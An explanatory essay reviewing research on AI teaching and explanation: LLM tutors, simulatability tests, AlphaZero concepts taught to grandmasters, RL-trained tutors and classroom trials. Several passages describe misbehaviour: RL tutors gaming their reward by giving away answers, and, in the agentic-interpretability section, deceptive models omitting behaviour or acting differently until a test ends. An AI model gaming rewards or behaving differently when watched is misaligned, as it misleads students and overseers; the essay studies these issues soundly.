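Their task uses a map of circles worth different numbers of points. A learner travels from the top to the bottom along connecting paths, collecting points. The learner knows only some of the paths and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the full map and the route that the learner took, and may reveal one path. In one example from the instructions, the learner collects 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. Another path leads from its second circle to a circle worth 3. The learner would have taken that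 path if it had known about it, so it must not have known. Revealing that path raises the learner's total to 6.

The Bayes-optimal teacher does this reasoning in full. It considers every set of paths the learner might know, T, and uses the observed route ζ (zeta) to work out how probable each set is. The value of revealing path x is then

U(x) = Σ P(T | ζ) × [V(T with x added) − V(T)],

where the sum runs over all the sets and V is the number of points on the best route for a learner who knows those paths.

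Each rival teacher leaves something out. One rules out only the sets that would make the observed route impossible, and does not account for whether a better route was available. Another ignores the route altogether. A third, the reward heuristic, does not model the learner and reveals the path that connects the most valuable circles. Others are based on how far down the map a path is, or on how many points it offers someone who knows the whole map. Harootonian and colleagues tested which of these teachers best predicted each language model's choices over 40 maps, penalizing teachers with more adjustable parameters.

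The study tested twelve models, the newest from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most came close to the best possible score, and the Bayes-optimal teacher was the best fit for the behavior of most models. People had been more divided on the same task, with one group reasoning about the learner and another relying on rules of thumb. Most models also tended to do worse on the maps that people found harder.

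A second experiment gave the models help during practice. Before teaching, some had to mark three paths that the learner probably didn't know, while others had to mark three that led to valuable circles. In an earlier experiment, people who marked the unknown paths taught better, even after the help stopped. The language models mostly marked sensible paths too, but their later teaching did not reliably improve. Some did worse, especially after marking the paths to valuable circles.

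### What the fit shows about minds

The good fit shows that most of these models chose much as a teacher who reasoned about the learner would, but not that they reasoned that way. Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned a complicated shortcut that maps routes and points to good advice without representing what the learner knows. On many maps even simple shortcuts work. In the example above, the path to reveal is also the one that connects the most valuable circles, so the reward heuristic chooses correctly.

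The high scores add less support than they seem to. The score for each choice is its value under the Bayes-optimal teacher's formula, divided by the highest value available on that map. A model that scores well has therefore mostly made choices like that teacher's, so its high score and its good fit to the teacher are largely the same evidence.

The instructions also supplied part of the student model, correctly stating that the learner had taken the best route it knew. The language models had to infer which paths the learner didn't know about, but not how it made decisions. Harootonian and colleagues suggest better ways to distinguish reasoning from shortcuts, such as testing the models on maps designed to make the shortcuts fail and with learners who choose routes in unfamiliar ways.

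The failure of the practice help could support either view. The model may already work out which paths the learner doesn't know, in which case listing them adds nothing. Or it may choose its advice by some other method, in which case it can list the paths correctly and still not use the list. Either way, developers can't assume that prompting a tutoring program to diagnose the learner first will make it teach better.

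It is hard for a tutor to work out what a pupil knows from conversation, because the evidence is scattered through whatever the pupil happens to write. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that try to extract this evidence, for instance by having a language model identify which skill each exchange involves and whether the pupil used it correctly. It cites work by Borchers and Shou in which language model tutors responded only weakly to information about pupils' errors. It also cites work in which tutors that were supposed to keep to a pupil's level drifted away from it over long conversations.

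A long record of somebody's thinking may not help much with a new subject. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, asked language models to approach a research problem as a particular AI researcher would. Giving Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 the researcher's papers on earlier topics barely changed how closely their reasoning matched the researcher's habits, compared with giving them nothing. Papers on the same topic as the problem helped considerably more. Another language model did the scoring, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that a tutor that has followed a pupil through a year of algebra may still need to ask how the pupil thinks about geometry.

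Most language model tutors don't explicitly model what the student knows. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 included an estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used it to choose what the tutor did next. Only 9 combined such an estimate with a defined teaching strategy and some measure of what the learner did afterwards.

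## Explanations tested by what people can do afterwards

In 1988, the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed grading learning programs partly by what they do for people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three grades. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data, but can't explain what it has learned. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols that people can read, such as a list of rules. An ultra-strong learner states it in a way that makes people better at the task.

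Ai and colleagues turn the top grade into an experiment. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group briefly studies some examples of the task, while the other studies the program's explanations. Both groups then put the material away and answer new questions. The effect of the explanations is

E = (average score with explanations) − (average score without them).

If the self-taught group averages 60% and the other group 70%, the effect is 10 points. The program is ultra-strong only if the effect is positive and too large to be a likely result of chance. This test is hard to pass because people learn a fair amount from examples alone. The effect can also be negative. According to Ai and colleagues, earlier trials found that explanations did harm when understanding them took more effort than solving the problem unaided.

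Researchers more often judge explanations by their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the model computes, or by their appeal, meaning how much people like them. A printout of every number in a neural network has perfect fidelity, but nobody would learn anything from it. Many of the explanation papers discussed earlier tested nothing beyond appeal.

An appealing explanation may not even have fidelity. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly most influenced an image classifier's output. Kim (2023) reports in *Alignment and Interpretability* that when she and her colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, making its predictions meaningless, the saliency maps were almost indistinguishable from those of the trained network. During her talk, Kim swapped the two sets of maps, then pointed out that the audience hadn't noticed.

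### Explanations written by language models

Some programs have met Michie's standard. Ai and colleagues cite two trials, one in which explanations taught people a winning strategy for a simple game and one in which they helped people rediscover merge sort, a method of sorting lists. In both, the program learned explicit logical rules, and experts wrote templates that turned the rules into words or pictures. Every new subject needs new templates, so Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

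The subject was active learning. Participants saw an electrical circuit with exactly one faulty gate and had to choose the first test to run. As in the search for the hidden threshold, the best test splits the remaining possibilities evenly. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that separates them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. Participants scored 1 for the best test available, 0 for a useless one, and something in between for the rest.

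A program first learned the logical rules for choosing tests. Two language models trained on computer code translated the rules into English, and a third model combined their translations into an explanation. For this last step the researchers used DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models. Three language models then graded the explanations, and human experts chose from the top quarter. For one of the three lessons, the experts had to reject other high-scoring explanations that did not take the circuit's structure into account.

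Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long over the questions. Of the other 144, 40 learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then attempted 15 new problems, five about circuits, five about finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three types, so the pipe and list problems tested whether people could transfer it.

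The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). Neither kind of explanation met Michie's standard for the participants as a whole, although a small benefit could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, readers of the experts' explanations beat both other groups on circuits by about one standard deviation, a large difference. Readers of the language models' explanations did no better than people who had only practised. On pipes and lists, the experts' explanations helped only in narrower subgroups, such as strong starters who also read slowly. Researchers who try enough subgroups will usually find a difference in one of them, so these results are better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial.

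The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test, while the language models' were longer and more elaborate. Ai and colleagues suspect that the extra length made the models' explanations less useful, but they did not vary length separately.

The grading models clearly preferred the longer style. They also gave the new method's explanations higher marks than the old hand-written templates for the game and for merge sort, even though those templates had taught people successfully. A current model might well write better lessons than the ones in this trial, but its developers could not establish that by having other language models grade the lessons.

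### Predicting what the system will do

Michie's test measures how well people perform the task. When people instead need to understand a particular system, including its flaws, the natural test is simulatability, meaning whether a person can predict the system's output on new inputs.

The two tests give different results when the system makes mistakes. Suppose a program makes the right decision on 90% of loan applications. A banker who always knows the right decision will predict the program's decisions correctly 90% of the time, even if she doesn't know how it works. An explanation can only improve her predictions on the other 10%, so a good test needs plenty of those cases. She also shouldn't see an explanation of the case she is predicting, since an explanation like "refused because the applicant's income is too low" gives away the answer.

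Examples can also serve as explanations. Bayesian teaching chooses them with the kind of equations that Shafto and colleagues used for teachers and students. Imagine a program that labels a mushroom poisonous if it has white gills. A user thinks there is an 80% chance that the program uses red caps and a 20% chance that it uses white gills. If the program labels a mushroom with a red cap and white gills poisonous, she learns nothing, because both rules predict that label. If the mushroom has a brown cap and white gills, the same label rules out red caps and raises her belief in the correct rule to 100%. Bayesian teaching scores each available example by the belief it would produce, so it would choose the brown-capped mushroom. Like any teacher, it needs a model of the student, because a user who was unsure whether the program used the gills or the stem would need a different mushroom.

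Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, ran a simulatability test with 127 people. The system was an imaginary phone app that decides whether somebody has drunk too much to drive, using a standard formula. The formula takes into account how much the person drank and over how long, their weight, their gender and whether their stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the right answer after each prediction, along with one of three messages:

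- 41 participants saw a counterfactual explanation, for instance that 3 units rather than 4 would have kept John within the limit.
- 43 saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units".
- 43 saw only a description, such as "John is over the limit".

They then predicted the verdict on 40 more people without feedback or explanations. Afterwards they rated how satisfied they were with the explanations and how much they trusted the app.

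| Message | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Half of the cases were over the limit, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The percentages cover 80 predictions across both rounds, so the counterfactual group got about four more right than the group with descriptions. This was the only significant difference in accuracy between any two groups. The gap was not significantly larger in the second round, although by then participants had seen all 40 explanations. Participants improved with practice on questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not on questions about weight, drinking time or units of alcohol.

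Part of the counterfactual group's advantage may come from extra data. From a message about John's 3 units, the reader also learns the app's verdict on a second, slightly different John. The two Johns are on either side of the limit, like the two examples that taught the hidden threshold, but with five features each pair locates the limit for only one kind of person. The causal message identifies a feature but not how much of it would have been acceptable.

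The ratings would have been a poor guide to what people learned. Participants given causal explanations were less satisfied with them and trusted the app less than those given counterfactual ones, but the two groups predicted its verdicts about equally well. The mismatch was more worrying in an earlier study, described by Warren and colleagues, of an app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rule-based explanations said they understood the app better than people who saw none, but they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

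Predicting a system's behaviour matters most where its mistakes can hurt somebody. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* that explanations gave people a better picture of how the cars behave. MIT News reported in September 2026 that the research had appeared in *Nature*, and described a system that helps people predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes.

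### Language models in place of participants

Human trials are expensive and hard to repeat, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried using language models as the participants. The models read the explanations and then took the test, whereas the judges in the circuit study graded explanations. The researchers gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier human studies and checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as the human results had.

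They compared rankings because a model may score far higher or lower than people overall and still get the order right. Their example is two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still agree about which of two rooms is warmer. The model is certain to get the order right if its errors on the two kinds of explanation differ by less than the gap between the human scores. In the blood-alcohol study, the counterfactual group scored only 2.2 points higher than the causal group. A model that scored 20 points too high with counterfactuals and 23 points too high with causal explanations would reverse the order.

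The models had probably seen the blood-alcohol formula in training, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about features with names like "x1". Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, so two or three of the 14 would have matched by chance.

The match is weak evidence that the program learns as people do, because the order follows the amount of information in each prompt. All the prompts contained the same labelled examples. The causal version added which feature mattered in each example, and the counterfactual version added the change that would have flipped the verdict. Any program that uses data well could produce this order. The human order is also uncertain, because the causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

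Agreement varied between studies, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human order perfectly in the blood-alcohol study. In a study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a medical model, both came closer to reversing the human order than to matching it. In a text classification task, the models did so well without explanations that adding them could improve results only a little.

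Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to human trials, for instance to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. The circuit study suggests that the method could mislead researchers if long explanations wear people out. A language model can read pages of text without getting tired, so it may not reveal the problem.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero found

In all the studies so far, someone already knew what the participants were supposed to learn. But DeepMind's program AlphaZero may have learned things about chess that no person knows. It became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without training on any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts nevertheless have close counterparts inside its network.

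The match may be worse in the parts of a network that matter most for its playing strength. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, and detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones.

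Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge and teach it to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each chess position. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on the one it likes best. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in which the favoured continuation scored higher than an inferior one at every step. In symbols, they solved

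minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where v is the direction, z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the favoured continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the inferior one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, makes most of them zero, so that each concept involves only a small part of the network. (For concepts that a plan tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)

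They searched for positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because the difference between the versions was probably something AlphaZero had learned late. They also concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than human games. In one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

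This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues then tested for teachability. For each candidate, they collected positions that illustrated it. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the illustrative positions improved considerably more, so they had learned something beyond generally good chess. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

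Schut and colleagues then filtered for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the main patterns of activity in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

Both filters are indirect. The student in the teachability test was a younger copy of its teacher, so it may pick up ideas that a person would not. The novelty test compares games, and a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play.

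The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or gave them any explanation in words. Kim, who worked on the study, said in her 2023 talk that this avoided the known failures of explanation methods but relied heavily on the grandmasters to work out the connections themselves.

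| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which let White give up the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four afterwards.

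### What four students can establish

Four students are enough to show that something is possible if the result has no other good explanation, but this result has several. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance, since Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random with only four per concept in each half. The grandmasters may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play strange moves, and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who already look for unusual moves.

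A control group would help show whether the concepts caused the grandmasters' improvement. Schut and colleagues compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when the student was a program, but not when the students were grandmasters. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then given everyone the same final test. If both groups had improved equally, the concepts would have contributed little to the improvement.

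The results for individual concepts are also hard to interpret. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so when one failed to learn a concept, we can't tell whether it was too hard or just didn't suit that player.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, because the 11 extra puzzles come from 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much weaker evidence against chance than a standard error of 0.12 would give.

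Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. It suggests that exceptional experts may be able to learn something from a superhuman program just by studying well-chosen examples. It doesn't show how often this works, how long the learning lasts or whether it helps the grandmasters win games. It also provides little evidence about less expert students, who may not be able to work out the idea behind unexplained solutions.

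### A model that explains itself

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can answer a grandmaster's questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model being studied should help people understand it. In most interpretability research, which they call inspective, researchers open up the model and examine its parts. In agentic interpretability, a person talks with the model, which keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused. The model uses this to decide what to explain next, without waiting for the person to ask the right question.

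Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and design puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask why an apparently good move fails. This would give the player much more help than the four grandmasters had, but Kim and colleagues report no experiments on it.

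They suggest testing an explanation by simulatability, which is whether a person who has read it can predict the model's outputs. For example, if a model's explanation is that it gives flowery answers higher scores, the person reads new answers and predicts how the model would score them. If researchers can't check the model's own judgments, they can measure a later effect, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

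Such experiments would be difficult to run. Everybody in a group reads the same explanation in an ordinary trial, but in a conversation the model's replies depend on what the person has just said, so no two people get the same lesson and nobody can repeat one exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development, with tests on real people as the eventual goal.

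A cooperative model can also be mistaken about itself. Kim and colleagues compare it to a native speaker who produces perfect sentences but can't state the rules of grammar. For example, a model may not know that it handles long documents badly, and so be unable to warn anyone. Kim and colleagues hope that the person and the model could discover such things together, with the person proposing test cases and the model showing what it does.

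The most serious problem is a deceptive model. Kim and colleagues accept that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for such a model, and that inspective methods are probably better suited to high-stakes safety work. Even an honest model can leave out important behaviour in conversation, and a deceptive one can do so deliberately. In 2025 they thought most advanced models were still cooperative enough for people to learn from, and they wanted researchers to do so while that remained true.

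They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during surgery. If the model's account of itself doesn't match the effects of the alteration, the account is either a mistake or a lie. They add that a deceptive model would struggle to keep its story consistent through a long interrogation. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence, and a more capable model would presumably struggle less.

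A prediction test gives some protection against false explanations if it includes the right cases. Suppose a model claims to rate answers only by accuracy but also favours long ones. If the longer answers in the test are also more accurate, a person who believes the model will predict its ratings well. She will discover the problem only if the test includes long answers that are wrong. A model that recognises the test could also rate answers only by accuracy until the test ended, and her predictions would all be correct even though she had learned something false.

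## Training a system to teach

Once researchers can measure how much a student learned from a lesson, they can train the teacher by reinforcement learning, using that measurement as the reward.

Suppose the student is a small language model that solves a certain maths problem in 4 of 16 attempts. The teacher, another language model, gives it a lesson on a similar problem. The student then solves the original problem in 10 of 16 attempts. The lesson removed half of the student's 12 failures, so its gain is 0.5. After another lesson, the student might have solved the problem in only 7 of 16 attempts, a gain of 0.25. The training algorithm compares several lessons in this way and adjusts the teacher's parameters to make it more likely to write lessons like the better ones. It repeats this with thousands of other problems.

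The students in this kind of training are nearly always programs, because the training requires more lessons than people could take. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, simulated eight conversations for each training problem. With 10,000 problems, a single pass would take 80,000 conversations.

### Tutors that give away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to tutor another, Llama 3.1 8B, in maths. They chose problems that the student solved on its own between 1% and 60% of the time. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem again with the conversation still in its prompt, and its success rate was the main part of the tutor's reward.

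A tutor can do very well on this test by stating the answer, so the researchers added a penalty. Other language models read each conversation, and if any of them judged that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful, the reward fell by a fixed amount, λ. Suppose students succeed 100% of the time when told the answer and 60% of the time when given hints. If λ is 0.3, the reward is 0.7 for telling and 0.6 for hinting, so the tutor learns to tell. If λ is 0.5, the reward for telling falls to 0.5, so the tutor learns to hint.

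| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Before training, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 11.3 points and gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. After training with a penalty of 0.75 or more, it raised the success rate further and gave away the solution less often. But the student never had to solve a new problem or work without the tutor's words, so the success rates measure how well the student does with help, not learning gains in the sense used so far.

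In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) instead test the student, again Llama 3.1 8B, on a variant of the tutored problem with different numbers or a different story. The student can reread what it wrote during the conversation, but the word "hidden" replaces everything the tutor said. Telling the student the original answer should no longer help, because the variant has a different answer.

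Surprisingly, the tutor kept giving away answers. Without a rule against this, a tutor trained on the new test gave the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student gained 0.23 on average. With such a rule, the tutor gave the solution in 31% of conversations, and its student gained 0.25. The student did about as well whether it worked out the solution or copied it into its notes. Giving away the answer therefore no longer raised the tutor's reward, but didn't lower it either, so training didn't change the habit.

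The rule gives the tutor a fixed penalty, whatever the student's gain, if another language model finds that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution. Macina and colleagues conclude that learning gain is the right objective for a tutor but not enough by itself. They tested this on their smallest model, with one training run for each version of the reward. Their largest tutor gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training.

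Such rates also depend heavily on the set-up. When Macina and colleagues tested the 2025 tutor on their own problems, with their own judge, it gave away the solution 83% of the time.

The reward did not specify any teaching technique, but training changed which ones the largest tutor used. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9% of its moves to 22%, and guiding questions from 23% to 41%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 4%, partly because of the rule against handing over solutions. On one set of maths dialogues, a separate scoring model scored this tutor's replies higher than those of human teachers 89% of the time. The tutors did not teach any people during the study, so this result does not show how well people would learn from them.

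### Explanations that help a smaller model

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher to write explanations for other language models. It receives both the problem and the correct solution, so it only has to explain how to get from one to the other. A small student model then reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward is

(student's log-probability for the correct solution) − λ × (mismatch between teacher and student).

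The log-probability is higher when the student more strongly expects the correct solution after reading the explanation. Even a poor explanation gets a score, so the teacher can improve gradually.

With this term alone, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution. The mismatch term is meant to prevent this by measuring how far the teacher's predictions for each word of the explanation differ from those of a student who has seen only the question. An explanation that starts with "the answer is 42" scores badly, because nothing in the question would lead the student to expect 42. An explanation that reaches 42 in small steps scores better.

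Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on the explanations, updating the students' parameters, and tested them without explanations on competition maths and graduate-level science. A student with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.2% before training and 49.5% afterwards, compared with 46.6% when the same model was trained on the worked reasoning of far larger models. The teacher also had only 7 billion parameters, but its explanations worked for a student with 32 billion, which reached 73.2%, compared with 71.5% from the larger models' reasoning. These leads are small, and on the 30 competition problems the smaller student's lead was a single problem. Still, these students learned something they could use later without help, which the students in the tutoring experiments never had to do.

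*Teaching Teachers How to Teach*, a proposal from 2025, applies the same idea to knowledge that people lack. It responds to the grandmaster chess study, whose method looks hard to extend to other subjects. A model that knows something about chess or a simpler game would write several explanations of it. A second model without that knowledge would read each explanation and answer questions, and the first model would be rewarded based on the second's scores. The proposal reports no results, and its student is also a program.

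Even if the training worked, the explanations might be useless to people, because two language models can develop shared associations that no person has, as with the number codes described earlier. Testing the explanations on a different student model would identify some that rely on such associations, but only a trial with people could show that people learn from them.

### What simulated students leave out

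The Llama student's parameters stay the same after every conversation, so it retains only what is in its prompt, and nobody can test whether it remembers a lesson a week later. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it also lacks a person's working memory, feelings and childhood misconceptions, but they chose it because it makes real mistakes. Other researchers prompt a stronger model to act confused, but that model's mistakes are fake, and it learns unnaturally well.

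*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a program that predicts whether a student's next reply will be correct. The researchers collect several tutor messages for each turn, written by people and language models. They train a small tutor to prefer the messages that the program predicts will lead to a correct reply and that GPT-4o rates as good teaching. The trained tutor increased the predicted rate of correct replies. But a tutor can get a correct reply by asking something very easy, and because the prediction covers only one turn, it doesn't show whether the question was useful or just easy.

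Looking only one step ahead also discourages techniques that take time to work. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and let the student work alone, which may slow the student at first but helps on later problems. Each of Macina and colleagues' training conversations covered a single problem, so the benefit of withdrawing help never had time to appear. By the end of training, their largest tutor had stopped assigning independent work.

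### Trials with people

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested chatbots in a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without a chatbot. Everyone then took a test on the same topic. According to KQED, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without a chatbot, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more, but their test scores were no different from those of students without a chatbot.

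Practice scores would therefore have been a bad reward for training these tutors. Students with the hint-giving chatbot had by far the highest practice scores and students working alone had the lowest, yet the two groups did equally well on the test. Students with ordinary ChatGPT also scored higher in practice than those working alone, but did worse on the test. Rewarding a tutor when the student solves the tutored problem carries the same risk if the student can still see the conversation.

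*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. AI help improved their immediate performance on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a trial that Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller led in a Harvard physics course. They compared a custom chatbot with a class in which students solved problems together and a lecturer gave feedback. The 194 students were split into two groups, and each group had one lesson of each kind. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), students learned about twice as much with the chatbot. It used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes that Kestin had prepared for it, and it was instructed to have students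 try a problem before it revealed the answer. The result is impressive and the comparison was a good one, but two lessons are little evidence of what a whole course with the chatbot would do.

An AI system can also help the human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 783 online maths tutors a tool that suggests replies when a child makes a mistake. The 1,013 children, in grades 3 to 6 in the southern United States, never saw the tool. Children whose tutor had it were 4 percentage points more likely to pass a short test at the end of the lesson, or 9 points if the tutor had a low rating beforehand. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise.

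The researchers had planned to use year-end maths scores as their main outcome. But children switched between tutors with and without the tool, so the researchers used the end-of-lesson tests instead. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool would raise year-end scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is tiny.

The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, gave 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools one of three kinds of help after a mistake in maths: a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it went out.

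| Help | Solved the same question on the second try | Solved the first question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutoring beat written hints by 26 points on the same question, but by less than 5 on the next topic. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The lead also partly reflects the work of the supervisors, who approved about three quarters of its drafts unchanged. They most often edited the rest to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. Macina and colleagues' tutor could also learn to keep asking questions, because its simulated student can't lose patience and leave.

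### The larger trials of 2026

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI platform for science revision, in English secondary schools. Pupils were randomly assigned to revise for half an hour a week with either Medly or any other resource. After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on a new test and the comparison group averaged 11.39. The difference is a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who began the trial took the final test, and more had dropped out of the comparison group. If the stronger pupils were the ones who left that group, the result overstates Medly's benefit.

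In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the Turkish study, taught Python to high school students in Taipei for five months. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

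The algorithm estimates each student's starting level, learning speed and highest reachable level, and updates these estimates using the student's code and chats. A language model judges, for instance, how many serious attempts the student made. Before choosing a problem, the algorithm uses the estimates to simulate many possible sequences of problems, picks the one that should leave the student knowing most, and assigns its first problem. It still plans with a simulated student, but that student is fitted to data from people.

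Among the 770 students Chung and colleagues analysed, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. The researchers equate this to as much as six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The trial shows that choosing the problems well helped, but it can't isolate the chatbot's effect because every student had it.

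Two large university trials then had opposite results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* covers 2,379 undergraduates at a US public university. Access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. Students' activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

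In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) instead let instructors design their own AI tools, mostly for applied science and maths courses. The tools included practice tutors, simulations and role-play with invented clients. The researchers randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. Nearly all the scores came from supervised exams on paper.

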